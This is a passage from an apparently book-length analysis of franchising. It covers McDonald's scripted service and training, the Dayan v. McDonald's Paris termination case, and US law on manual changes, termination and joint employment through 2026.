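McDonald's has also tried to standardize how workers talk to customers. The sociologist Robin Leidner studied this in 1986 and 1987, first as an observer at Hamburger University and then as a crew member in a restaurant. She described the work in *Fast Food, Fast Talk*, and the Los Angeles Times reported on her findings in *Service With a Scripted Smile* (1993). Workers called customers "guests" and memorized the Six Steps of Window Service, a fixed sequence for serving someone at the counter. They had to be cheerful and polite at all times, and also to "be themselves".

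Leidner compared McDonald's with Combined Insurance, a Chicago company that sent agents out to make sales calls. Its trainees rehearsed their words, gestures, intonation and eye contact, and learned jokes for breaking the ice. Several times a day they stood up and shouted that they felt healthy, happy and terrific. The company discouraged them from listening to country music, because songs about cheating and heartbreak might spoil their optimism. McDonald's cared how its workers behaved at the counter, but it did much less to change how they felt.

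A script is harder to enforce than a cooking time, and it can fail even when the worker follows it perfectly. Forty seconds of heat has much the same effect on every frozen patty, but customers may be in a hurry, hard of hearing or already angry. Leidner thought a rigid routine could itself provoke bad behaviour, because employees have no authority to depart from it when a customer has an unusual problem.

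McDonald's seems to have come to a similar view. By 1993 it let counter staff use their own phrases. "We can't write the words for them," said Shirley Rogers, then dean of Hamburger University, who admitted that the company had once controlled counter service more closely.

### Hamburger University

Turner also led the training programme, Hamburger University, which began in the basement of a McDonald's in Elk Grove Village, Illinois. It produced 275,000 graduates between 1961 and the beginning of 2013, or about 5,000 a year. By then it had a campus at the company's headquarters in Oak Brook.

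Most of these graduates were there to learn how to run a restaurant rather than how to cook. In the 2013 agreement, franchisees promised to enrol themselves and their present and future managers at the university or at another centre that McDonald's chose. McDonald's paid for the buildings, teachers and materials, while the franchisee paid for travel, lodging and wages. The company can hardly teach every restaurant worker directly, so it trains the managers, who then have to train everyone else.

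In Britain the company had its own courses, which Atherton's statement describes. Trainee managers spent 12 to 16 weeks in a restaurant, where they learned every crew job and basic management. After a hygiene course and a 200-question multiple-choice exam, they went to London for a five-day course in operations. Later courses covered finance, personnel and equipment maintenance. An outsider who wanted a franchise had to pass the whole programme.

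Much of the teaching was about dealing with people. Managers practised telling a worker "you have come in late twice this week, why?" instead of "you are lazy". One course spent three hours on recognising good work. Another spent four hours on a "managerial grid", which sorts managers into five styles according to their concern for production and for people.

Crew training was more closely scripted. On the first day, a manager or experienced colleague read to new workers from a prepared text, and nobody could work in the kitchen before passing a test on fire, health and safety. New workers then learned one station at a time under constant observation. They could not work at a station alone until they had scored at least 90 per cent on two checklists that an assessor filled in while watching them. Those who also passed a class on the station received a star for their badge, and the results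 counted towards their pay reviews.

But Bell found that some restaurants had fallen behind on the checklists and that some new workers had started with very little training. He saw no evidence that this had harmed hygiene, but it does show a weakness of training through managers. They decide whether a new recruit is ready, and may decide too early when they are short of staff.

### What the text leaves out

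Vanderbilt University describes kitchens where a sign on the equipment at each station explained how to do the job and how long it should take. A trainee who forgot something could look up at the sign. Yet workers generally needed two to four weeks to become proficient at a station. They could read the instructions in a few minutes, so they must have spent most of that time practicing, such as learning to keep up when several timers sounded at once.

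The bin worker's job was the hardest to write down. He wrapped the finished hamburgers and decided how many more the kitchen should make. If he asked for too few, a queue formed, and any surplus was thrown away after ten minutes. The best bin workers knew how the weather and local events affected demand, and they watched the car park for large groups. Restaurants usually gave the job to their most experienced people.

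Even people who had the documents wanted an experienced manager. In 1958 three of the men behind the Urbana restaurant set up a near copy of it in Peoria, under the name Sandy's. They had the plans, the formulas and two years' experience as franchisees, but they still brought over the Urbana manager to run the new one.

McDonald's failed to keep the original recipe for its Big Mac sauce. When Turner came out of retirement in 2003 to help restore the taste of some of the food, he noticed that the sauce had lost its flavour. He had to get the recipe from the Californian supplier who had helped to develop it.

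A chain can later build into its system some knowledge that seems to depend on experience. In 2000 McDonald's began to move its American restaurants to a kitchen called Made for You. Staff cook patties according to the sales they expect each hour and keep them in a heated cabinet for up to 20 minutes. They assemble a hamburger only when an order appears on a screen. Nobody has to guess how many finished hamburgers customers will want in the next ten minutes, so the bin worker's skill matters much less. Special orders also became easier, because in the old kitchen a customer who wanted no onions had to stand aside and wait for the next batch. However, the new kitchen was slower for customers with standard orders.

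### The argument about skill

Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that modern management takes the planning of work away from workers, which makes them cheaper and easier to replace. McDonald's is an obvious example for writers who share this view. The magazine article *Scripted Talk*, in Dollars & Sense, quotes Leidner's remark that the corporation had made "almost every decision" about crew tasks in advance. It links such work to alienation, exhaustion, stress and very high quit rates, and argues that more humane ways of organising work can be just as effective. Schlosser's *Fast Food Nation* (2001) describes fast-food workers who earn hourly wages, get no benefits and work only when their employers need them. Employers can offer such terms more easily when a detailed manual lets a replacement learn the job in a few weeks, though the manual doesn't oblige them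 to.

In *The McDonaldization of Society*, the sociologist George Ritzer argues that McDonald's principles of efficiency, calculability, predictability and control are spreading to the rest of life. Penman quotes his warning that they may "become a system that controls all of us".

*"Lean" service* (1998) defends the production-line approach but acknowledges that researchers and practitioners commonly challenged Levitt's idea by then. It argues that service companies should copy newer, more progressive manufacturing methods, as it says Taco Bell and Southwest Airlines have done.

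The criticism is also more convincing for counter service than for cooking. Ending a cook's guesswork about whether a hamburger is safe does little harm and may spare a customer a serious illness. Counter workers can often see what a customer needs better than the person who wrote the script could, so taking away their discretion does more harm.

Leidner expected to find the routines oppressive but came away with what she called "more of a mixed view". Workers at McDonald's generally liked the routines because they made the job easier, but minded having to stay polite when a customer was rude. According to the publisher's summary of her book, some workers resented the uniforms and rigid scripts, while others felt that a routine gave them some protection from unpleasant customers. A worker who is only reciting the company's words can take an insult less personally.

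Telephone operators gave a similar answer. U.S. West had let its operators drop their "canned phrases", and most enjoyed using their own words. But the training manager told the Los Angeles Times that a few of the older ones still wanted someone to "just tell me what to say". This may be because some operators answered up to 800 calls a day.

Leidner's finding is good evidence that workers don't always experience a script as a loss, but it probably understates how many do. In a job with high turnover, the workers who most dislike the routines are likely to leave first, so a researcher behind the counter mainly meets people who can tolerate the routines.

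## Field inspection and termination at McDonald's in Paris, 1971–1984

However good its manual and training are, McDonald's has to send somebody to check whether a restaurant follows them. In *Dayan v. McDonald's Corp* (1984), the Appellate Court of Illinois described in detail how McDonald's inspected its restaurants in Paris in the 1970s and what it did about a franchisee who kept failing to meet its standards. The franchisee, Raymond Dayan, had sued in Illinois to stop McDonald's from ending his contract. He lost after a 65-day trial and again on appeal.

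### The annual inspection

McDonald's staff testified that under the standard contract a field consultant fully inspected each restaurant at least once a year, over two or three days. The consultant looked at every part of the operation, filled in a standard form and went through it with the franchisee point by point. Between 30 and 90 days later he came back unannounced and gave the restaurant letter grades for quality, service and cleanliness, which McDonald's calls QSC, and a permanent overall grade. The consultant and his superiors also made "work visits" during the year. McDonald's described its present programme, PACE, as an "always-on" assessment in a letter to the UK Parliament.

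Because the grades came with the return visit, a franchisee had at least a month to fix the problems the consultant had found. He also gained little by scrubbing the kitchen for a single day, since he didn't know when the return visit would be.

The consultant both coached franchisees and inspected their restaurants. Robert Beavers, a McDonald's director who had joined the company in 1963, described the relationship in his testimony at the London libel trial, transcribed in McSpotlight's *Day 123* (1995). He said an organisation chart would link him to his own employees with a solid line and to franchisees with a dotted one. Consultants worked from nearly 40 regional offices in the United States, visited the restaurants and checked their paperwork. They could tell a franchisee what to do only on matters the licence or lease covered, but this still left them a good deal of authority, because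 the licence bound the franchisee to the operations manual.

A consultant's coaching and grading can interfere with each other. A franchisee who admits that his evening crew skips the temperature check may get help training them, but he also gives the consultant something to write on a form that the company's lawyers may read. A bad grade after months of coaching also suggests that the consultant coached poorly. Still, someone who has spent three days helping to fix a kitchen's problems probably understands them better than a stranger with a checklist would.

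### From coaching to default

If a restaurant fell short, the consultant drew up a programme of corrections and visited often to help with it. McDonald's repeated the whole inspection within six months. If the consultant failed to bring the restaurant up to standard, the regional manager intervened. If the regional director decided that the franchisee could not or would not meet the standards, McDonald's suggested that he sell to a qualified buyer. McDonald's sent the case to its legal department only if he refused, and the lawyers would not start default proceedings until they were satisfied that the field staff had given "maximum effort".

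A sale suits both sides better than a lawsuit, because McDonald's gets a new franchisee and the old one is paid for his business. The threat of termination is also milder than it looks, because a franchisee who expects to be allowed to sell has less to fear from failing.

Even a declared default did not close a restaurant. Another McDonald's executive, whom the transcripts call Mr Stein, explained in McSpotlight's *Day 139* (1995) that the company could not just tell a franchisee "you are out". Unless the franchisee agreed to leave, the company had to ask a court to get its name off the building, and he kept trading under the McDonald's name in the meantime.

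### One per cent without field service

Dayan was an interior decorator who worked on Ray Kroc's house and then ran McDonald's restaurants in Chicago, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ronald McDonald on Trial* (1981). Kroc persuaded him to exchange his Chicago territory for the French market. Dayan sued when McDonald's failed to hand over France, and in 1971 the two sides settled on a master licence for Paris. The licence had a 30-year term, by the end of which he was to have at least 166 restaurants.

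During the negotiations, McDonald's had offered him three arrangements. The first was its standard contract, under which he would pay a royalty of 3 per cent of sales and get the full field service, and McDonald's would buy and develop the sites. The second was an equally owned joint venture. The third was a developmental licence at 1 per cent, under which he would find his own sites and get no help unless he ordered and paid for it.

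Steven Barnes, who ran McDonald's international division, and Donald Lubin, its outside lawyer, testified that they urged Dayan to take the 3 per cent contract. Barnes told him he would have to spend more than the two-point difference to develop Paris properly by himself. Lubin warned him that Caribbean franchisees on 1 per cent licences were struggling to meet the standards because they never asked for help. Dayan insisted on the 1 per cent rate, which was to rise in half-point steps to 2.5 per cent from July 1991.

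Although Dayan paid a lower royalty, he agreed to meet the same standards of quality, service and cleanliness as everyone else, and each restaurant's operating licence required it to follow the manual.

His choice made some financial sense. By 1981 his restaurants had annual sales of more than $30 million, according to The Harvard Crimson, and two per cent of that is $600,000, which would have paid for plenty of experienced managers. But he had to spend some of the saving on the work that field consultants would otherwise have done. McDonald's also had less reason to help a franchisee who paid so little. The trial judge observed that under such a licence the company felt justified in "standing aside and watching the operator struggle".

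### Six years of warnings

The trial judge found that McDonald's had helped Dayan in Paris. Barnes looked for sites with him, found him suppliers, negotiated lower prices, sent advisers and arranged loans beyond what the contract required. Dayan never asked for this help in writing, and McDonald's never charged him for it.

The results were poor, according to the McDonald's witnesses whose evidence the Appellate Court of Illinois summarised. Dayan opened his first restaurant even though McDonald's staff thought it was unfinished. He served no pickles, charged extra for ketchup and mustard, and kept the straws and napkins under the counter. He refused to take a refresher course at Hamburger University. When the staff complained, he replied, "If they don't like it, they can buy me out."

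In June 1974 Barnes found the restaurants filthy and thought that "the only likeness that I could see to McDonald's was the sign". He complained again in October 1975. In June 1976 he gave Dayan six months to improve before a formal inspection, but the inspection took place eight months later.

Two McDonald's employees, Allin and Sollars, carried out that inspection in February 1977. They visited every McDonald's in Paris, fully inspected four and partly inspected a fifth. Allin called them the worst stores he had ever seen. They also used the visit for coaching. Over eight days they demonstrated the approved techniques to the crews, wrote cleaning checklists for the managers and spent nearly eight hours discussing remedies with Dayan. When they returned in June and July, little had changed and some restaurants were dirtier.

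McDonald's considered declaring a default at that point, but instead wrote in July that a default was justified and that it would wait six months. Dayan had already turned down an English-speaking operations man and asked for a French-speaking one to run his training centre. Sollars put him in touch with a suitable manager, Michael Maycock, whom Dayan hired in October.

At the end of March 1978, McDonald's asked a court in Paris to appoint officials to inspect the restaurants. After reading their findings, it sent Dayan a formal notice of default on 14 April. Under the contract, the notice gave him 60 days to correct the problems. In May, McDonald's sued him for trademark infringement over a new restaurant he was building without a licence.

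Dayan responded in June by suing in Chicago, where the judge ordered McDonald's not to terminate the franchise during the case and to license the new restaurant. The judge feared that Dayan would otherwise go out of business before the court decided the case. He remarked that "McDonald's is not acting in good faith here", though he had not yet held an evidentiary hearing. The Appellate Court of Illinois upheld his order later that year.

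In January 1979 the trial court ordered that the French judges would decide the facts and that it would be bound by their findings. The Appellate Court of Illinois reversed the order because it doubted that a court could hand over its fact-finding. The case went to trial in Chicago, and the trial was still going on in October 1981. By then three and a half years had passed since the 60 days' notice, and Dayan's restaurants still carried the McDonald's name.

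### Ten-hour inspections and 159 reports

In TIME's *Big Mac Attack*, a McDonald's spokesman said that anyone who stayed too long in a Dayan restaurant would come out with grease on his clothes. McDonald's was in the middle of a lawsuit and had every reason to criticize the restaurants, so both his claim and its own inspectors' reports were open to doubt. The court's *huissiers*, officers who establish facts for French judges, were better witnesses because they took their instructions from the Paris court.

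Five of them inspected restaurants in April and September 1978, for 10 to 12 hours at a time. They recorded kitchen cleanliness, equipment temperatures, cooking times, how long food sat after cooking and how long customers waited. They also took many photographs, and their testimony in Chicago lasted more than nine days.

Dayan argued that the huissiers were really working for McDonald's, which had paid their fees, and that their reports were hearsay because they had destroyed their original notes. The appeal judges answered that McDonald's paid only because it had made the request to the French court, and that destroying the notes was customary. They accepted the temperatures and times in the reports as copies of what the huissiers had written down on the spot. A McDonald's technician accompanied each huissier and may well have influenced what the huissier measured. But some of the problems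 the trial judge listed were obvious without a technician, such as a cup hung from the ceiling to catch dripping grease, dogs defecating where food was stored, and insecticide mixed with the chicken breading.

Dayan also wanted to show that McDonald's tolerated bad restaurants elsewhere. At his request, the company handed over 30,000 to 40,000 field reports. His lawyers discarded nearly all of them, hired students to visit other restaurants, and collected reports from city health inspectors. They offered evidence on 159 of more than 6,900 restaurants worldwide, about 2 per cent.

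The trial judge refused to admit the reports, and the appeal judges agreed. Dayan could not use them to argue that the real standards were lower than the written ones, because he had testified that the manuals set out the standards and that a licensee must follow them completely. Nor could he use them to argue that McDonald's usually tolerated failure. The 159 restaurants were all on the 3 per cent contract, so McDonald's had a duty to help them before it could declare a default, whereas Dayan had declined to pay for that help.

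This is a sound reading of the contracts, but one of the court's supporting arguments is weaker. Every report that Dayan offered contained at least one failing grade, and the judges took this as a sign that McDonald's did not accept poor standards. But a failing grade proves only that an inspector noticed a problem. If the restaurant then carried on unchanged for years, McDonald's was still tolerating the problem.

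### Good faith and motive

The contract allowed McDonald's to terminate if Dayan did not cure a default within 60 days of written notice. Illinois law also reads a duty of good faith into every contract, so a party with discretion must not use it arbitrarily or for an improper purpose. Dayan argued that McDonald's had broken this duty because its real aim was to regain the Paris market. He said this motive made the termination unlawful even if his restaurants were bad enough to justify it.

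The appeal judges rejected this. They held that good faith required McDonald's to have good cause, a rule that several states, including Illinois, had by then written into statute. A franchisee who substantially breaks the agreement can't reasonably expect to keep the franchise, even if the franchisor has other motives for ending it. The judges would have needed to consider McDonald's motives only if it had lacked good cause. The trial judge had considered them anyway and found that the violations were the only reason for the termination.

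Dayan also argued that McDonald's had given up its right to insist on the standards by tolerating his restaurants for so long. This argument could be a serious risk for a patient franchisor, but the judges gave it little attention because Dayan had not pleaded it properly. He had spent the trial maintaining that his restaurants met the standards and that McDonald's had invented the evidence against them, so he could not easily claim that McDonald's had knowingly put up with the dirt.

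On 16 April 1984 the appeal court confirmed the termination. Dayan kept all his restaurants and could compete with McDonald's, but he could no longer use its name.

### Patient enforcement or a valuable market

Dayan's suspicions had some basis. By his account, as reported in The Harvard Crimson, McDonald's left him almost alone until the hamburger caught on in Paris in 1976, sent inspectors the following year, tried several times to buy him out and then terminated the licence. His lawyers produced letters in which senior executives called him a "son of a bitch" and wanted him removed "at all costs". Halfway through the trial the judge, Richard Curry, refused to dismiss the case and cited "high level intrigue" at the company, though this ruling meant only that McDonald's had a case to answer.

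The company also had a good deal to gain. On annual sales of $30 million, the standard 3 per cent royalty would bring in $900,000, compared with $300,000 at 1 per cent. By 2012, France had become McDonald's second most profitable market (Walt, 2012, *Le Big Mac attack is back*). The executives could not have been sure of that in 1977, but they could see that the existing restaurants were busy.

However, the warnings began at least two years before the business took off. Dayan pointed out that no written reports from the early years confirmed them, so the evidence for them is largely the testimony of Barnes and his colleagues. But Dayan himself confirmed that McDonald's had demanded changes in training, maintenance and ingredients. A company that only wanted an excuse to terminate would probably not have spent eight days teaching his crews to clean, or found him a training manager three months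 after writing that a default was justified.

The restaurants were almost certainly as bad as McDonald's said. Its motives are harder to judge, and it could have had both. The market's growing value gave the company a reason to want Dayan out, but it also meant that McDonald's would lose more money by ignoring dirty restaurants there. The company might have been patient for longer in a city where it expected few sales.

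Economists have used the case as an example of free riding. LaPlante (2005), summarising research by Francine Lafontaine and Kathryn Shaw, describes Dayan as a franchisee who saved on costs while the chain's reputation suffered. This explanation fits the missing pickles, and perhaps the restaurants on the Champs-Élysées, where many customers were presumably tourists, but it fits the rest of Paris less well because Dayan held the licence for the whole city. A Parisian disgusted by one of his restaurants had no other franchisee's McDonald's nearby to avoid, so Dayan would have borne much of the harm himself. Bad management may explain the dirt just as well.

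### Franchisees who never went to trial

McDonald's tried to remove other franchisees besides Dayan. Edwin and Jennie Baal sued in November 1980 to keep their restaurant in Grand Junction, Colorado, according to a court record published by Leagle. Stein recounted in McSpotlight's *Day 138* (1995) that McDonald's declared a franchisee in Puerto Rico in default over poor standards in the early 1970s. While that case was in court, the franchisee sold out to Don Miller without telling the company. Fred Turner saw that Miller was investing in the restaurants and was willing to work with him if he moved to the island. Miller refused, so Turner cut off all help and continued with the default. Miller closed the restaurants in about 1975 for financial reasons. Here too the company's critics suspected another motive, a union agreement that the earlier franchisee had signed.

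Disputes like these reach court only after coaching has failed and the franchisee has refused to sell, so they provide little evidence of how ordinary cases end. The description of the standard inspections also comes from McDonald's witnesses, who had reason to describe the service at its best because the company's case depended on contrasting the help 3 per cent franchisees received with the help Dayan had turned down.

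Some restaurants may have had much less attention. At the London trial, Dave Morris, a defendant, suggested to Stein that inspectors had completely missed the incompetence of a franchisee who had 12 restaurants and had been with the company for perhaps ten years. This was a hostile question rather than a finding. Beavers testified that franchisees very rarely broke the law, but he acknowledged that McDonald's kept no statistics on such violations.

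McDonald's gave Dayan's lawyers tens of thousands of field reports, which might have shown how inspection usually worked. Someone could have used them to count how many restaurants failed, and how many of those later improved, changed hands or lost the licence. But Dayan's lawyers were looking for bad restaurants and had no reason to count the good ones.

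## Laws on termination and on liability for control

A franchise contract may run for 20 years, and the franchisor will rewrite the manual many times in that period. Raymond Dayan lost his McDonald's franchise in Paris for breaking rules that McDonald's alone had written. The law limits how freely a franchisor may write such rules and how easily it may remove a franchisee who breaks them. It also determines when a franchisor with this much control over an outlet is liable for what happens there.

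### How the manual binds

Normally neither side can change a signed contract alone. *Franchise Agreement Drafting* (Mullin and Waddell, 2005), a guide for lawyers, explains that franchisors get round this with a contract that obliges the franchisee to follow the manual and allows the franchisor to revise it. Some contracts also incorporate the manual, so courts read its whole text as part of the contract. The franchisor can then set a new cooking temperature, for example, that binds every franchisee without a new signature.

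Secrecy is another reason to put the details in a manual. The franchisor has to show the contract to prospective buyers, including those who never sign, and in many states the public can read it. Disclosure rules require the franchisor to show only the manual's table of contents, so a buyer may commit for decades to following a manual he hasn't read.

Some terms, such as the royalty rate, clearly don't belong in the manual, because a franchisee would have bought nothing definite if the franchisor could raise the royalty by issuing a new page. In less obvious cases, courts often ask whether the franchisor used its discretion reasonably. The hairdressing chain Great Clips told franchisees to charge whole-dollar prices, such as $8 or $9 but not $8.50. A court upheld the rule because franchisees could still choose the amount and offer discounts. White Hen Pantry, a chain of convenience stores,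 ordered franchisees to stay open 24 hours a day and ended the contract of one who didn't. A Wisconsin court refused to rule for the chain without a trial, because state law might require the chain to show that the new hours were reasonable and essential.

Incorporation can also bind the franchisor. In *Carlock v. Pillsbury* (1989), ice-cream franchisees complained that Pillsbury was whipping more air into the ice cream it sold them, which made it cheaper and less dense. Their manual's figures for how much ice cream each serving used depended on the air content. Because the contract incorporated the manual, the judge thought Pillsbury might have broken the contract by changing the recipe, and let the claim proceed.

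McDonald's recently won a dispute over revised standards. According to the trade magazine Restaurant Business, George Michell ran 37 of its restaurants and sued after the company declined to approve his daughter as a franchisee. He also objected to a 2023 standard on how closely owners must be involved in their restaurants, which affected whether he could renew his franchises. According to *Michell v. McDonald's Corporation* (2025), a summary of the decision by the law firm Buchalter, his contract claim failed because the contract required him to meet McDonald's standards, including any later revisions, and did not promise renewal. The judge held that the general duty of good faith could not override such clear terms.

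The decision concerned only renewal, not termination during a contract, and the judge did not decide whether McDonald's had applied the standard fairly. He let Michell continue with a claim that the company had treated him worse than white franchisees with similar labour-law problems. A franchisor may therefore be free to change its standards but still have to defend how it applies them.

### Fees added after signing

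Franchisees who answered a 2023 request for comments from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complained most about changes to manuals. The FTC staff report *Risks to Small Business Success in Franchising* describes some of the changes. One franchisee had agreed to close at nine and now had to stay open until half past nine for online orders. Another said a revision had added a $100,000 penalty clause. Nobody checked these accounts, and people with a grievance are more likely to comment. About 40 per cent of the franchisees who commented supported the existing rules, while about 30 per cent wanted regulation of the relationship after the sale. Dairy Queen told the commission that franchisors need to make changes to keep up with customers, competitors and the law.

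The FTC's July 2024 *Staff Guidance on the Unlawfulness of Undisclosed Fees Imposed on Franchisees* states that a franchisor may be acting unfairly, and so illegally, if it imposes a fee that was in neither the contract nor the disclosure document, even if the fee is in the manual. The guidance relies on a case about Orkin, a pest-control company that sold lifetime termite protection for a fixed annual charge and later raised the charge. The FTC found this unfair even though Orkin had deceived nobody at the time of sale, and an appeals court agreed.

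In its press release, the FTC was more emphatic and called undisclosed fees illegal outright. But the guidance is only the staff's view and does not bind the commission, and each case still depends on its facts. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), the International Franchise Association objected that the guidance would restrict franchisors unnecessarily. The guidance also does little about changes that cost franchisees money without being fees. Opening for an extra half hour each day might cost a franchisee $15 a day in wages, or over $5,000 a year, while the franchisor collects only a royalty on any extra sales.

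### What termination takes away

A franchisor could sue for damages each time a franchisee breaks a rule, but it would have to prove the breach and put a price on the harm, which is hardly practical for a minor breach such as a sticky floor. Klein argues that franchise contracts are largely self-enforcing, because a franchisee who fails an inspection may lose all the outlet's future profits.

In the earlier worked example, a franchise with few repeat customers had to be worth about $77,000 more to the franchisee than his next best option if inspections caught slacking in one year out of four. If the law gives him a chance to correct the problem, so that only one detected lapse in three leads to termination, a slacking franchisee's yearly risk of termination falls from a quarter to a twelfth. The franchise then has to be worth about $230,000 more than the alternative. For the outlet with mostly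 local regulars, the figure rises only from $4,200 to about $12,600. The franchisor can offer better terms, inspect more often or run the outlet itself, all of which cost money.

The same dependence leaves an honest franchisee vulnerable. Suppose he has spent $400,000 on signs, seating and equipment that would sell for $100,000 second-hand. If the franchisor can terminate at will, it could offer him $150,000 for a thriving restaurant, and he would do better to accept than to lose the brand name and sell the equipment for $100,000. Economists call the $300,000 he could not recover a sunk investment, and a franchisor who exploits it is acting opportunistically.

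Klein answers that a franchisor who did this would get a bad reputation and find it hard to recruit franchisees. That strongly restrains a chain that opens thousands of outlets a year and needs people to pay for them, but it's a much weaker restraint on a chain that has stopped growing or whose new owners plan to sell it soon. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell an opportunistic termination from a deserved one, because nearly every outlet breaks some rule in a long manual.

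Like the judges in Dayan's case, a federal appeal court in 1998 disregarded a franchisor's motives once the franchisor had proved a serious breach. A McDonald's in Jacksonville, Florida, had failed the company's cleanliness and food-safety standards. The franchisees, the Robertsons, said McDonald's really wanted to move the restaurant to a more profitable site. The judges replied that this would not matter even if it were true, according to FindLaw's *Enforcement of Quality Standard/Rejection of Claim of Pretextual Termination* (2008), written by one of McDonald's lawyers in the case. The rule makes sense when a kitchen is dangerous, but it may also allow a franchisor with a bad motive to end a franchise by inspecting thoroughly enough to find a serious breach.

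### Disclosure and the right to stay

American law protects franchisees in two ways. One is through disclosure laws, which regulate the sale. The FTC's Franchise Rule, issued in 1978, requires franchisors to give buyers information about fees, obligations and much else before they commit. The rule doesn't stop a franchisor from using a harsh termination clause that it has honestly disclosed.

Only some states have relationship laws, which regulate dealings between franchisor and franchisee after the contract is signed. Wisconsin forbids a company to end a dealership, or substantially change its competitive circumstances, without good cause. Indiana prohibits contracts that let the franchisor make substantial changes without the franchisee's written consent. Congress has passed a law of this type for petrol stations, the Petroleum Marketing Practices Act, but none for franchising in general.

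Iowa's Franchise Act of 1992 was among the strictest laws on termination. It lets a franchisor terminate only for good cause, defined as a legitimate business reason, such as the franchisee's failure to meet an important and lawful term of the contract. The franchisor must first send a written notice giving its reasons and allow the franchisee a reasonable time, from 30 to 90 days, to fix the problem. When a field consultant finds a filthy kitchen, for example, the franchisee keeps the franchise if he cleans it properly in that time.

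The franchisor can skip the waiting period in some cases, such as when the franchisee has abandoned the business or the outlet is an imminent danger to public health. A franchisee therefore gets time to clean a dirty dining room but may not get time to fix a problem with undercooked meat. To refuse renewal, the franchisor must generally give six months' notice and have good cause or another reason the act accepts. Michell's contract claim might have gone differently under such a rule. Franchisees cannot waive these protections.

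The act also makes a franchisor's treatment of other franchisees relevant, because a termination must not be arbitrary compared with what the franchisor has done in similar cases. Reports on other restaurants, like those the Illinois judges excluded from Dayan's case, could be central in Iowa. A chain there has good reason to grade every outlet by the same standard and record how it responded to each failure, because leniency towards one franchisee may help another challenge a termination in court.

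Franchisors fought the act, and courts held that Iowa could not apply it to contracts already in force. A somewhat milder statute covers contracts signed since July 2000, but it also requires good cause.

### What the laws did to franchising

If termination keeps franchisees honest, then laws that make it harder should lead chains to franchise less. Brickley, Dark and Weisbach tested this in *The Economic Effects of Franchise Termination Laws* (1991) by comparing states with and without such laws. Chains franchised a smaller share of their outlets where the laws applied, and the difference was concentrated in industries with few repeat customers, as one would expect if the laws had made free riding harder to prevent. They also found from share prices that franchisors lost value around the passage of California's law in 1980.

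A comparison between states can't easily separate the effect of a law from whatever led the state to pass it. Perhaps franchisees in some states were already doing badly and persuaded their legislators to pass a law. Franchising would then be less common in those states even without the law. The bias could also run the other way, since a state with many franchisees has many people to lobby for a law.

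Klick, Kobayashi and Ribstein dealt with part of this problem in *The Effect of Contract Regulation* by comparing each state with itself before and after a change in the law. They found that when states restricted termination, franchising fell, and companies did not open enough outlets of their own to make up for it. Employment in franchised industries also fell. This suggests that the laws reduced the number of businesses and did not merely change who owned them.

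But such a study can estimate the effect of these laws only from states whose law changed during the years it covers. Many of the laws date from the 1970s and early 1980s, so the result may depend heavily on a few later ones, such as Iowa's. If Iowa's restaurants had a few bad years in the 1990s for some other reason, that could look like an effect of the law.

Whether the effects were harmful is also debatable. A fall in franchisors' share prices may mean that the law moved money from franchisors to franchisees, as its supporters intended. Even a fall in the number of outlets could benefit people who would otherwise have put their savings into a bad contract, though job losses are harder to defend.

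The two studies make it fairly likely that termination laws discourage some franchising, but they provide much less evidence about why. Neither measured the restaurants' hygiene or service, so the claim that franchisees became careless once they were harder to remove remains an inference from where chains chose to franchise. Franchisors may simply have wanted to avoid the legal costs.

### When control creates liability

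American trademark law requires a franchisor to control the quality of what its outlets sell, so it can't avoid these difficulties by leaving the outlets alone. If it lets anyone use the name on anything, it risks losing the trademark. But the more closely it controls an outlet, the easier it is for an injured customer or a mistreated worker to argue that the franchisor was really in charge and is vicariously liable. Vicarious liability means legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. An employer is usually liable for an employee's careless driving on the job, while a customer who hires a taxi is not liable for the driver's.

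Most courts ask whether the franchisor controlled the outlet's daily operations, but some ask more narrowly whether it controlled the particular thing that caused the harm. Under the narrower test, a franchisor that sets cooking times for chicken but doesn't control how staff mop the floor is more likely to be held liable for food poisoning than for a customer's slip. Franchisors often win. In 2025 a customer in Texas who said he had broken a tooth on something in a hamburger lost his claims against the chain before trial, according to Buchalter's *Martinez v. Freddy’s Frozen Custard* (2025).

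In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza*, the harassment case, a California trial judge ruled for Domino's, but an appeal court thought the manual's detailed rules might show that the franchisee was not really independent. The state's supreme court sided with Domino's by four votes to three. It held that a franchisor is liable for such harassment only if it has kept or taken a general right of control over hiring, direction, supervision, discipline, dismissal and other relevant daily conduct at work. The court found that detailed rules about pizza did not establish that right.

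The three dissenting judges thought a jury should have heard the case. After the worker complained, the area leader had told the owner to get rid of the assistant manager, and the owner felt unable to refuse. The majority did not think this proved that Domino's controlled dismissals. The dissent has a point, since advice is harder to ignore when it comes from someone who can help to end your contract. But holding Domino's liable might have led area leaders to say nothing when they heard about harassment.

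Franchisors try to protect themselves from liability with a clause that leaves the outlet's daily affairs to the franchisee. The clause can also take away control that the franchisor wants. Mullin and Waddell describe Promus, a hotel chain whose manual promised every guest satisfaction. If a hotel failed to settle a complaint, Promus settled it and sent the hotel the bill. One hotel refused to take part, and in 2003 a court in Tennessee agreed that the manual conflicted with the contract, which gave Promus no right to direct the hotel's daily affairs. In another case, the manual of the fast-food chain Sonic made the company the final judge of complaints by franchisees' staff. Workers tried to hold Sonic liable as their employer, and Sonic won, but that provision had helped expose it to the claim.

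### Joint employment in late 2026

A joint employer shares legal responsibility for workers another firm has hired. A franchisor that is a joint employer may have to bargain with the workers' union or pay the wages they are owed. The test for joint employment varies from law to law, and the best-known American test has changed repeatedly.

In 2015 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to organise in private firms, broadened its test for joint employment in a case about the waste company Browning-Ferris. It narrowed the test with a rule in 2020. It issued a broader rule in 2023, but a federal court struck that rule down before it took effect. In February 2026 the board formally restored the text of the 2020 rule, under which a company is a joint employer only if it exercises "substantial direct and immediate" control over another firm's workers. Bloomberg Government's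 *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule* (2026) notes that this changed nothing in practice. The Service Employees International Union was then challenging the 2020 rule in a federal appeal court, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Wage law has its own test for joint employment. In April the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) proposed basing it on whether a company hires and fires the workers, supervises their schedules or conditions to a substantial degree, sets their pay and keeps their employment records. Being a franchisor would not count towards joint employment, and neither would setting quality standards or providing a sample staff handbook. Comments closed on 22 June, and the department seems not to have issued a final rule by early December.

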